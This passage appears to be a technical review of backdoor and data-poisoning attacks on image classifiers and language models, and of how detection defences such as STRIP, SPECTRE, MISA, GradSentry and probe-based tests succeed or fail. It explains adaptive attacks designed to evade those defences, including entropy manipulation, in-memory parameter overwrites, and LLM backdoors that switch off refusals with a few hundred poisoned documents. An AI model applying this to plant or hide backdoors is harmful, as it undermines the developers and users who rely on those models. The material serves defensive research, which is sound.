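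Planting can also change PSBD's result directly, because PSBD picks its dropout rate by comparing the training set with the trusted images, and the planted images widen the gap between the two. The chosen rate may then work better on the planted trigger than on the attacker's. A defender can make the test harder by planting fewer images and several kinds of trigger, including warps and faint patterns, but can only plant triggers that somebody has already thought of.

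Published results for a defence are a poor substitute for testing it on the defender's own model. *TARE* tested BackdoorBench's fine-tuning defence, which repairs a backdoored model by training it further on clean data. After the repair, the attack success rate averaged 1.5% on BackdoorBench's own models and 36.9% on the models *TARE* had trained.

The defender may also find a common pattern in the flagged images and test the new model with it. A low success rate would be encouraging, but the attacker may use a stronger version of the trigger later. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack of this kind, Adaptive-Blend, in which the training images carry a weakened trigger and the attacker saves the full one for the finished model. A pattern copied from the training data could therefore fail on a model that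 still responds to the full trigger.

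## Triggers that defeat perturbation tests

Adaptive-Blend is an adaptive attack, meaning it was designed with knowledge of the defence it has to evade. It keeps the full trigger out of the training data. STRIP and related defences rely on four assumptions, and an attacker can design around each of them.

| What the test assumes | How an attacker breaks the assumption | Is supplying data enough? |
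|---|---|---|
| The trigger works on any input | Limit the backdoor to certain classes, or make a separate trigger for each image | Yes for classes, and in some versions for separate triggers |
| The trigger survives the disturbance | Choose a trigger that blending wipes out | Yes |
| The trigger overrides the rest of the input | Add images that carry the trigger and have correct labels | Yes |
| The attacker has not shaped the model's entropy | Train the model to give clean and triggered inputs similar scores | Only for a crude version |

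The last column matters because the attacker differs between the two uses of STRIP. A defender who uses it at run time may face the contractor who trained the model and controlled every step. A defender who uses it to clean a training set and then trains the model themselves faces someone who could only supply data.

### Backdoors limited to certain classes

A source-specific backdoor works only on images from classes the attacker picked, called the source classes. The attacker also puts the trigger on images from other classes but leaves their labels correct. Gao and colleagues explain that without those images, the model would learn to respond to the trigger in images from any class.

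The CIFAR-10 test used seven source classes, from airplanes to frogs, with horses as the target class. The trigger worked on 98.20% of images from the source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. This weakens STRIP because a triggered airplane blended with a truck is partly a truck, and the trigger rarely works on trucks. The model's prediction can then change from blend to blend, as it does for a clean input.

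Gao and colleagues found that the entropies of 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered ones still had visibly different distributions. They conclude that a defender who had some triggered images could probably detect the backdoor by studying the lowest-entropy inputs, but concede that STRIP appears ineffective without such images. They leave that problem to future work and don't report how many triggered images the test missed. STRIP normally sets its threshold from clean images alone, so the need for triggered ones suggests that the two groups' entropies overlapped too much for that threshold to work.

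Seven source classes out of ten is also a mild case, because an image drawn at random for blending comes from a source class 70% of the time. With one source class, that would fall to 10%. This fits the result of Guo and colleagues, who measured an AUROC of only 0.617 for STRIP on a one-class backdoor.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why attackers might not use such backdoors. An attacker who wants to fool the model on particular inputs can instead use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an ordinary model misclassifies them. This requires no access to the training data or the model's parameters. In federated learning, an attacker may also be unable to alter images of classes that only other participants hold.

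Neither reason is very reassuring. An attacker who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit doesn't need the trigger to work on other signs, so they lose nothing by limiting the backdoor to stop signs. An attacker can also plant such a backdoor just by supplying data. Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned and 150 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images to create a source-specific backdoor, TaCT, with an attack success rate of 96.5%.

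They also found that SPECTRE, a different kind of defence, can catch TaCT. SPECTRE examines the training images' internal representations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each image just before it chooses a class. In the target class, poisoned images usually form a cluster separate from the clean ones. SPECTRE removed all 150 TaCT images and only 0.2% of the clean images, but on GTSRB it removed none of the TaCT images.

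### Triggers that the blend erases

STRIP's designers worried that blending might wipe out faint triggers, but their own tests with transparent patches were encouraging. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) tested many more triggers in *MISA*. They trained 376 backdoored models with fixed triggers, including patches of several shapes in several places, scattered pixels, noise, Instagram-style filters and smooth patterns over the whole image. Another 33 models responded to small patches that changed shape, colour and place between images. They kept only models with an attack success rate of around 90% or higher, so weak backdoors cannot explain most of the missed detections.

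The table gives the average TPR, then the FPR, for STRIP and for the paper's own test, MISA. STRIP's threshold is set for an FPR of 1%.

| Images | STRIP, fixed triggers | STRIP, changing patches | MISA, fixed triggers | MISA, changing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 49.8% / 1.8% | 89.9% / 2.2% | 90.8% / 0.5% | 96.4% / 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.9% / 0.6% | 88.2% / 2.0% | 97.6% / 27.7% | 98.5% / 21.2% |
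| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% / 3.0% | 96.6% / 3.0% | 98.6% / 15.0% | 100% / 14.4% |
| GTSRB | 26.2% / 0.0% | 16.5% / 0.0% | 99.3% / 18.7% | 99.9% / 19.1% |

One way a perturbation test can fail is that the added image erases the trigger. Suppose a trigger pixel has a brightness of 0.3 and the pixel beside it 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the defender adds a white area of another image at full weight, both pixels exceed the maximum and become 1, so the trigger vanishes. If the defender averages the two images instead, the pixels become 0.65 and 0.9, and the trigger survives at half its contrast. In one of Kiourti and colleagues' examples, a trigger on a traffic sign disappeared against the white part of a second sign, and the model gave the second sign's label.

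The trigger's position also affects the test. Digit images usually have empty corners, so blending one with another hardly changes a patch in the corner. A patch in the middle gets blended with the main object of the other image. STRIP relies on triggered images having lower entropy than clean ones, but on some traffic-sign models with triggers in the middle, they had higher entropy. The original square trigger was in the bottom-right corner, which is close to the best case for the test.

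The GTSRB result is hard to reconcile with the original one, in which STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered traffic signs. Gao and colleagues tested one trigger on one model, while the 26.2% is an average over 132 models. The standard deviation across those models was 37.4 points, so STRIP probably worked well on some and almost never on others. The threshold was also too strict, giving an FPR of about zero instead of the intended 1%. A looser threshold would have caught more, though Kiourti and colleagues report that across all their models STRIP's TPR stays below MISA's at higher thresholds too.

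MISA first estimates how much each pixel, or each internal feature of the network, contributed to the prediction. If the pattern of contributions looks unusual compared with clean images, MISA pastes the most influential features into 100 clean images from other classes, rather than blending whole images. It flags the input if the network then assigns at least half of those images to the class it predicted for the input.

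The method flags 14% to 28% of clean images on every dataset except MNIST, which would make it tiresome to use on a stream of mostly clean inputs. It takes about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction and needs access to the network's internals. Like STRIP, it assumes that the trigger works on any image, because the pasted features have to change the class of randomly chosen images. Triggers in the centre of the image were still among the hardest to find, with a TPR of 89.1%.

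### Triggers that change with the image

Changing the trigger from image to image does not by itself defeat STRIP, which found 88% to 97% of the changing patches on three of the four image collections. Each patch works on any image, so whichever one is present still determines the prediction during blending. On those three collections, STRIP did worse on the fixed triggers, probably because they include filters and image-wide patterns.

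A trigger that works only on the image it was made for is harder to detect with perturbation tests. Nguyen and Tran published an input-aware attack of this kind in 2020. A generator network computes a trigger for each image, and the attacker trains the model to ignore triggers made for other images. When a test blends the input with other images, the trigger no longer matches the image underneath, so the model should respond much as it would to a blended clean input.

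The original form of this attack requires control of training, because the attacker trains the generator and the model together. Qi and colleagues tested a data-only version, which they call Dynamic. With 150 poisoned images, it reached a 97.5% attack success rate on CIFAR-10. They did not run STRIP against it, but SPECTRE removed 99.8% of the poisoned images. On GTSRB, SPECTRE again removed none.

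The evidence is mixed on whether STRIP detects ISSBA, which uses image-specific noise as its trigger. Guo and colleagues found STRIP no better than guessing, while Li and colleagues found that it caught most of the poisoned images, including 95.4% on Tiny ImageNet. A model may learn what the noise patterns have in common, in which case each pattern would also work on other images, as the changing patches do. STRIP's success would then depend more on the individual model than on the type of trigger.

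### Correctly labelled images that carry the trigger

In an ordinary backdoor, every training image with the trigger has the target label, so the trigger alone predicts the label perfectly. An attacker can weaken this link by adding images that carry the trigger but keep their true labels. Li and colleagues call this a confusion strategy.

Suppose there are ten classes, and half of the triggered training images have the target label while the other half, drawn evenly from all classes, keep their true labels. The target label then appears on 55% of the triggered images, and each of the other nine labels on 5%. If a model's predictions depended only on the trigger and matched these proportions, their entropy would be about 2.4 bits, compared with zero for an ordinary backdoor. With two correctly labelled images for every poisoned one, the entropy would be about 2.9 bits, close to the maximum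 of 3.3.

The model can still learn the backdoor by taking the rest of the image into account. Qi and colleagues argue that this helps the attacker in two ways. The model can no longer learn a trigger signal so strong that it outweighs everything else in the image, because it would then misclassify the correctly labelled images. It also cannot treat the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the image's content. A blending test is designed to detect both of these behaviours.

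WaNet, which warps an image slightly, combines this strategy with a trigger that may not survive blending, since the second photograph adds unwarped edges. In tests by Li and colleagues, STRIP did about as poorly against it on GTSRB (3.7% TPR) and Tiny ImageNet (8.7%) as on CIFAR-10. However, an attacker who can only supply data has to poison more of the training set. Qi and colleagues had to poison 2% of it to make WaNet work to a useful degree, compared with the roughly 0.3% they used for most other attacks.

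### Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch

Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend for an attacker who only supplies data. They aimed it at defences such as SPECTRE that separate clusters of internal representations, and reported tests against STRIP only in an appendix. Like the older Blend attack, it spreads a faint picture over the image, but each triggered training image carries only a random half of the picture, and half of these images keep their correct labels. A companion attack, Adaptive-Patch, draws on four faint patches in training and uses two opaque ones at run time.

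Adaptive-Blend did well against SPECTRE, its intended opponent, which removed only 6.9% of its poisoned images, compared with 96.4% for the plain Blend attack. The table shows STRIP's results against the same attacks on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate (FPR) of about 10%. Each attack used 150 mislabeled images.

| Attack | Attack success rate without a defence | STRIP's TPR on the training set | STRIP's TPR at run time |
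|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 21.3% | 99.9% |

On the training set, STRIP found about one of the 150 Adaptive-Blend images and discarded nearly a tenth of the clean ones. This agrees with the 1.4% TPR that Li and colleagues measured, so the 80.9% in *RPP* looks like the exception.

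The result for plain Blend is more surprising, because Blend has no correctly labelled triggered images. Li and colleagues had found that STRIP caught 99.3% of Blend images when they made up 10% of the training set. Here they made up 0.3%, and STRIP caught 17.3%. Other details of the two experiments may differ, but the most likely explanation is that a model trained on only 150 examples of a faint trigger learns to respond to it without the trigger dominating its predictions. Some of Adaptive-Blend's stealth against STRIP therefore comes from using few images and a faint trigger.

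Whether STRIP detects Adaptive-Patch depends heavily on when the defender runs the test. The faint patches in the training data mostly escaped detection, but the two opaque patches that the attacker used at run time dominated the prediction, and STRIP flagged almost all of those inputs. A defender who failed to remove the poisoned training data would still have caught the attack at run time.

The attacker can respond with a weaker trigger at run time, and Qi and colleagues measured what that costs.

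| Trigger at run time | Attack success rate | Share of triggered inputs that STRIP flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two opaque patches | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| A different pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| The original pair, partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% |

If both rates cover the same inputs, at least 24.7% of attempts with the transparent pair succeed and pass the test (the difference between the two columns). At most 1% of attempts with the opaque pair can do both. One success in four may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it may be too low for someone with a single chance to get past a face-recognition gate.

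Adding correctly labelled images that contain the trigger also makes the attack less successful. When Qi and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images at 150 and raised the number of correctly labelled triggered images from zero to 450, Adaptive-Blend's success rate fell from 89.0% to 56.5%. The clustering defences found the attacks much more easily when the number of poisoned images approached 1,000.

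Other defences had uneven success. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, reduced Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2% of images, but Adaptive-Blend still worked on 72.4%. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the model under the guidance of a copy fine-tuned on clean data, reduced the rates to 19.5% for Adaptive-Patch and 9.5% for Adaptive-Blend, but it also lowered clean accuracy from about 92% to 81%.

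PSBD, the dropout test, catches both WaNet and Adaptive-Blend, probably because it doesn't require the trigger to dominate, only that the model keep putting the poisoned image in the target class under dropout. This helps little against attacks like SIG, which adds a wave pattern to images of the target class without changing any labels, because the poisoned images really do belong to that class.

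### An attacker who supplies only one class

An attacker can mount an attack like SIG with very little access. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) consider a supplier who provides only the images of a single class, such as a user who submits photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system. The supplier can't mislabel anything and doesn't know the other classes or the victim's model.

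If the supplier adds the trigger to randomly chosen images, the attack is fairly weak, because the model can recognise those images by their ordinary features and so relies little on the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues instead put the trigger on images that are unusual for their class, which makes the model rely on it more. On CIFAR-10, with the wave pattern on 10% of the target class (1% of all the data), this raised the attack success rate from 60.5% to 80.6%.

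They then ran STRIP and found similar entropy for clean and triggered inputs. They show this in a plot without detection rates, so it is weaker evidence than the tests with Adaptive-Blend. The result is still plausible, because a trigger that covers the whole image and already fails on about a fifth of inputs without blending should fail more often when a second photograph is blended over it.

### Models trained to hide their entropy

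An attacker can also leave the trigger unchanged and alter how the model responds to blended images. Gao and colleagues tried this attack, which they call entropy manipulation, against their own test. They took 600 CIFAR-10 images with the large trigger and the target label, blended each with ten other images, and gave the 6,000 blends random labels. This trained the model to make nearly random predictions on blended triggered images. The attack success rate stayed at 99.95%, clean accuracy was 86.61%, and the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlapped.

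Gao and colleagues argue that a defender can still recognise a model trained this way by looking at clean inputs alone. The model had learned to make near-random predictions on every double exposure, including those made from clean inputs, so clean inputs always scored above 3.0 bits, out of a possible 3.3. In the earlier test with the same trigger, clean inputs averaged 1.11 bits with a standard deviation of 0.31, so 3.0 is about six standard deviations higher. The scores also no longer followed a normal distribution. The results on GTSRB were similar.

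This reply works only if somebody looks at the entropy scores. Software that automatically computes a threshold from the clean scores would set it very high and pass the triggered inputs, which score just as high. High entropy also doesn't prove an attack, since Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect that strong regularisation can raise the entropy of every kind of input. A defender who sees high entropy has good reason to question whoever trained the model, but no longer has a working test.

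The crude version needs only data, but its 6,600 poisoned images would make up nearly 12% of the training set. Most would be visible double exposures with random labels, so anyone who looked through a sample of the data would find them quickly.

Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, removed the change in entropy used to detect triggers. Their attacker breaks into the computer running a model and overwrites some of the model's parameters in memory. To find the new values, the attacker retrains part of the model with an extra penalty. The penalty grows as the average or spread of the entropy of the model's predictions on blended inputs moves away from its value before the attack.

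After Costales and colleagues attacked an MNIST model, clean and triggered inputs had nearly identical entropy distributions, and both matched the original model's. STRIP's bell-curve threshold would therefore hardly change, and at a preset false positive rate of 1%, the test would flag only about 1% of triggered inputs. Costales and colleagues show the distributions but don't report detection rates. They tried this only on MNIST, although they also attacked a CIFAR-10 model, a malware detector and a model that steers a car.

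Adding the penalty to disguise the attack lowered the model's clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36% and the attack success rate from 99.97% to 95.16%. The error rate on clean digits therefore tripled, from 0.88% to 2.64%, or 176 extra mistakes in 10,000 digits. A defender who knows the model's earlier accuracy and measures it again would notice the drop. Comparing the parameters in memory with a stored copy would be a more direct check. Costales and colleagues point out that making the memory read-only should block the attack, but that an attacker could strike before the system applies the restriction, or reverse it from inside the program.

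This attack requires control of the training objective, so someone who only supplies data cannot carry it out. The contractor in STRIP's original threat model already has that control and could add the same penalty. STRIP is therefore more vulnerable to this attack when it checks a model from an untrusted source at run time than when it is used to clean a training set, because in the second case the defender trains the scoring model.

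The same distinction applies to PSBD's adaptive test, in which the attacker also added a penalty to the training objective and still failed to hide the poison. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can poison the data but has no insight into training, so the penalty gave the attacker more power than their threat model allows.

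## Applying the tests to language-model data

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of instructions and good answers, which teaches it to do as users ask and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can poison the data for either stage. RONI is difficult to use on pretraining data because there is so much of it, and STRIP is difficult to use on free text, which has no fixed list of classes.

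### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how the size of the training set affects an attack on a large language model (LLM). They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter in the standard runs, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

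The measure of success was perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable and high when the text is gibberish. A rise of 50 means noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was not protected by being trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

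Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These were simple backdoors, and the ones planted in pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning, so the experiments do not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant. They still change the detection rate a defender should require of a filter. If an attack fails with 100 poisoned documents and succeeds with 250, a filter is safe when it leaves no more than 100, so against *n* poisoned documents it needs a TPR of at least 1 − 100/*n*.

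| Poisoned documents | The attack still works at or below a TPR of | The attack fails at or above a TPR of |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 60% |
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

A required TPR of 60% is modest, but the attacker can raise the requirement by publishing more poisoned pages. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's 260 billion training tokens come from about 260 million documents, and 10,000 poisoned documents would still be less than 0.004% of the total.

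At that size, an FPR of 1% would discard 2.6 million clean documents. Losing them would probably do little harm, but nobody could read 2.6 million documents to find 250 poisoned ones, so the defender would not learn whether an attack had happened.

### Retraining at this scale

Five trials of RONI on 260 million documents would take about 1.3 billion training runs. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models for their main experiment, which they describe as the largest of its kind. A small base set made RONI practical for spam, but a language model trained from scratch on 20 documents cannot write a sentence, so its mistakes can't be used to measure the harm a 21st document does.

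Leaving out all the poison at once might not reveal it either. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. On each of eight standard benchmarks, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's, and on four it was slightly higher.

The random-subset method of Lin and colleagues needs fewer models, but finding 250 poisoned documents among 260 million would still take about 112,000 pretraining runs with a constant of 16 in their formula.

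Fine-tuning sets are small enough for these methods. With 1,000 clean and 10 poisoned examples, RONI would need 5,055 short training runs and the random-subset method about 1,600. Testing the examples in groups by source would take only 21 runs if they came from 20 suppliers. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy such data from outside contractors, so records of each example's source probably exist.

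The defender still needs a measurement that shows the damage. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and compared their general abilities with those of matching models fine-tuned without poison. Average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean models' accuracy. Scores on one of these benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. Backdoors that switch off refusals lowered the score, while backdoors that make the model hostile raised it. RONI based on TruthfulQA would therefore keep the data that makes the model hostile. A defender could instead treat any unusual change as suspect, but would need a clean model for comparison.

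### When the answer is free text

Running a model on a text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so using STRIP with 100 altered copies of each document to clean a pretraining set would take about 33 times as much computation as training on the set once. Checking prompts at run time takes much less computation, but the defender has to decide what counts as an unchanged answer.

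A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens the maximum entropy is 16.6 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for ten classes. The simplest adaptation of STRIP computes the entropy of the model's probability distribution over the first token it generates. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tests this version against a backdoor that activates when the prompt is longer than 90 tokens. Each perturbed copy of a prompt gains about 60 tokens of unrelated text. Prompts of 25 to 34 tokens gave almost no signal because many of their copies were still too short to activate the backdoor. As the prompts got longer, their copies activated it more consistently and the entropy fell.

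A harmless prompt of 60 tokens would therefore look triggered, because its copies exceed the limit although the prompt does not. That false alarm would still be evidence that the model is backdoored. Replacing words instead of adding them, as STRIP-ViTA does for text classifiers, would roughly preserve the length.

The first token may give little information about the rest of the answer. To adapt STRIP to models that answer questions about pictures, *Phantasia* (2026) blends the pictures and measures the perplexity of the whole generated text. This detects most of the recent attacks on such models quite easily, because they make the model produce nearly the same text for every picture. *Phantasia* also introduces an attack that evades the test because its malicious answers depend on the picture.

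A defender can also compare the answers with each other, but counting shared words is unreliable. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two captions that mention the same neon pharmacy sign, one about people crossing a street and the other about a building. A word-overlap score can rate them as similar, while GPT-4 classified them as different. GPT-4 also made mistakes, and its loose instructions counted two texts as similar if one contained part of the other's meaning.

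*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares answers by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When two different triggers each made a model answer the same harmful request, only 4 of 99 pairs of answers had a similarity score below 0.65, the paper's threshold for calling answers substantially different. Answers to the same question tend to be alike anyway, so high similarity is weak evidence of a trigger.

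Refusals cause a similar problem. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon will probably still refuse when the defender mixes harmless text into the request. If its refusals start with the same word 98% of the time and with one other word otherwise, the entropy of the first token is about 0.14 bits, and STRIP would flag the request although it has no trigger. A backdoor that switches off refusals can have the opposite effect, because the model then writes a different answer for each perturbed copy, which raises the entropy and lets the triggered request pass.

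### Changing the prompt and comparing models

In *Probe before You Talk* (2025), the defender chooses a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, called the probe, and joins it to each incoming prompt. The model still refuses the probe when the prompt has no trigger, even if that prompt is harmful. A trigger makes the probability of a refusal drop sharply, so the defender flags any prompt that causes such a drop. The method requires no access to the model's parameters. It is designed for backdoors that remove refusals, so it would probably miss one that inserts a company's name into summaries.

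Other tests look for the trigger in the text. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes several, including ONION, which deletes words and checks how much each deletion changes the text's perplexity. A rare word that makes a sentence much less predictable is suspicious. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares ONION with its own method on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of poison. With ONION, the attack success rate was still above 80% in 11 of the 16 combinations and below 20% in only four. The model's accuracy on clean questions fell by 8 to 25 points. ONION did worst overall when the trigger was a biblical writing style, which has no single odd word to delete.

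A defender can also test a fine-tuned model without knowing any trigger prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt. Across 120 such chains, backdoored models drifted towards short, informal replies and words about security and data, whatever the starting prompt. The clean version of one model stayed on topic for all ten steps. But 80% of the user messages in the poisoned training set were trigger prompts, so the models had learned to imitate such prompts. An attacker who needs only a few hundred examples would leave a much weaker trace.

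### Poison tied to a whole task

An attacker may not need a trigger in the prompt at all. In task-level poisoning, the fine-tuned model inserts the attacker's content whenever it does a certain kind of task, for example by mentioning Guatemala in every short poem. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for such content by comparing the model's output with that of the base model from which developers fine-tuned it:

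1. Collect prompts for 141 kinds of task. Have the base model continue each prompt by up to 64 tokens, and give the same text to both models. Compare their next-token probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and keep the three tasks on which they differ most.
2. Sample 90 answers per task from each model. Look for phrases of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's.
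3. Report poisoning if such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to one of the tasks.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 models. Each had trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| Version of the test | Correct results on 108 poisoned models | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Told the poisoned task, no comparison with the base model | 107 | 96 of 430 task checks |
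| Told the poisoned task, with the comparison | 64 | 0 of 430 task checks |
| All three steps | 56 | 1 of 30 models |
| Phrase search on all 141 tasks | 16 | 21 of 30 models |

The first row shows how common stock answers are. Without the base model as a reference, the test wrongly flagged 28 of the 30 clean models. Even with the reference, it flagged a clean model that had learned to summarise dialogues and often wrote "make sure".

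The 56 correct results look better considering that many of the attacks were weak. Only 53 of the 108 models produced the attacker's content in at least 60% of their answers, and the test identified the right task for 45 of those. It missed two attacks that made poems mention birds, because the base model's poems already did.

The first step is sensitive to the clean training data, since ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. When Sun and colleagues used clean examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the test identified the right task for at most 2 of 12 models, down from 8. Keeping ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8, but generating answers took more than three times as much computation. The defender's list must also contain the poisoned task. When they removed it, the test classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

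They also gave the defender access to the model's internal states. This did not find the poisoned task better than comparing outputs did.

### Reading the gradients of training examples

GradSentry, a method from Zhao and colleagues, looks inside the model. It checks training examples before fine-tuning begins, so unlike STRIP applied to a training set, it doesn't need a model that has already learned the backdoor. For each example, the defender computes the gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. GradSentry uses only part of the gradient of the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into token probabilities.

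A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits this gradient into separate directions and gives the strength of each. The defender takes the 16 strongest and scales their strengths to add up to 1. If the results are *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, the score is

−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ log *p*₁₆) / log 16.

The score is the spectral entropy of an example's training update, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If one direction has 85% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is 0.30. If all directions are equal, it is 1. High scores are suspicious here, whereas STRIP flags low ones because it measures the entropy of predictions. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, while a poisoned one has to teach both the task and the backdoor, which spreads the update over more directions.

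The defender plots the scores of all examples, looks for one peak of low scores and another of high ones, and puts the threshold in the valley between them. If there is no clear valley, the defender sets the threshold to 0.7.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 0%. Its published F1 scores imply a false positive rate below 1% on three datasets and 8% to 10% on the fourth, WebQA. On unpoisoned data, it removed 10.6% of the examples in WebQA and less than 1% of those in the other datasets.

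A defender may not need such a high TPR. A competing method, GraCeFul, missed about 35 to 39 of WebQA's 340 poisoned examples, and the attack success rate was still 0%. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor fails when too few poisoned examples remain, although the number needed surely differs between attacks.

All the poisoned examples ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues say that this ending dominates the gradient, so GradSentry may be detecting an out-of-place ending rather than a backdoor. Their adaptive attack added harmless sentences to the question and included more of the correct answer but kept the link, and GradSentry still found every poisoned example. They did not test an attacker who chooses poisoned examples for their low scores, or poison that changes only the tone of an answer.

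GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so 260 million documents would take 60 to 150 days on one graphics card, or a few hours on a thousand. Web documents are longer than these questions and would take more time, but still far less than retraining. The threshold is a bigger obstacle, because 250 poisoned documents would not form a visible peak among 260 million scores. Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

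| Method | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| STRIP on the first token, as in *MetaBackdoor* | The model's output probabilities, some clean texts |
| The probe in *Probe before You Talk* | The model's outputs, a harmful request that it reliably refuses |
| Sun and colleagues' comparison | Outputs of the fine-tuned model and its base model, with the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens; a list of tasks |
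| Zhao and colleagues' gradient test | The training data and the model's parameters |

### How far to trust the results

Hughes and colleagues tested whether a defender can recover the trigger itself. In their scenario, the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three methods that search for a trigger using the model's gradients never found it.

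Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger among the candidates they ranked and put the candidates where the attacker had put the trigger, which is help a real defender would not have. They also warn that a token can cause the behaviour without being a trigger. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token led to compliance with harmful requests 53% of the time. Refusals this fragile would also undermine the probe test, since many harmless prompts might break them. Hughes and colleagues note that such fragility is itself suspicious, even if the defender never finds the trigger.

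The strength of the backdoor also affects detection. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tests three detectors that inspect a finished text classifier. It plants backdoors in three ways: with ordinary training settings, with much longer training at a higher learning rate, and with little poison and a low learning rate, stopping once the trigger worked 70% of the time. In 12 of 18 comparisons, both unusual kinds of training made backdoors harder to detect than ordinary training did. On a hate-speech dataset, one detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%.

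Yan and colleagues used only RoBERTa, a fairly small model, and none of the three detectors perturbs inputs. Perturbation tests are probably vulnerable to the same changes. A backdoor trained just until it works may not dominate the prediction once the defender mixes in other text, much as STRIP missed most Blend images when they were only 0.3% of the training set. Yan and colleagues expected very long training to make the model respond only to the exact trigger. If so, replacing one word of the trigger could turn off the backdoor and make the input look clean.
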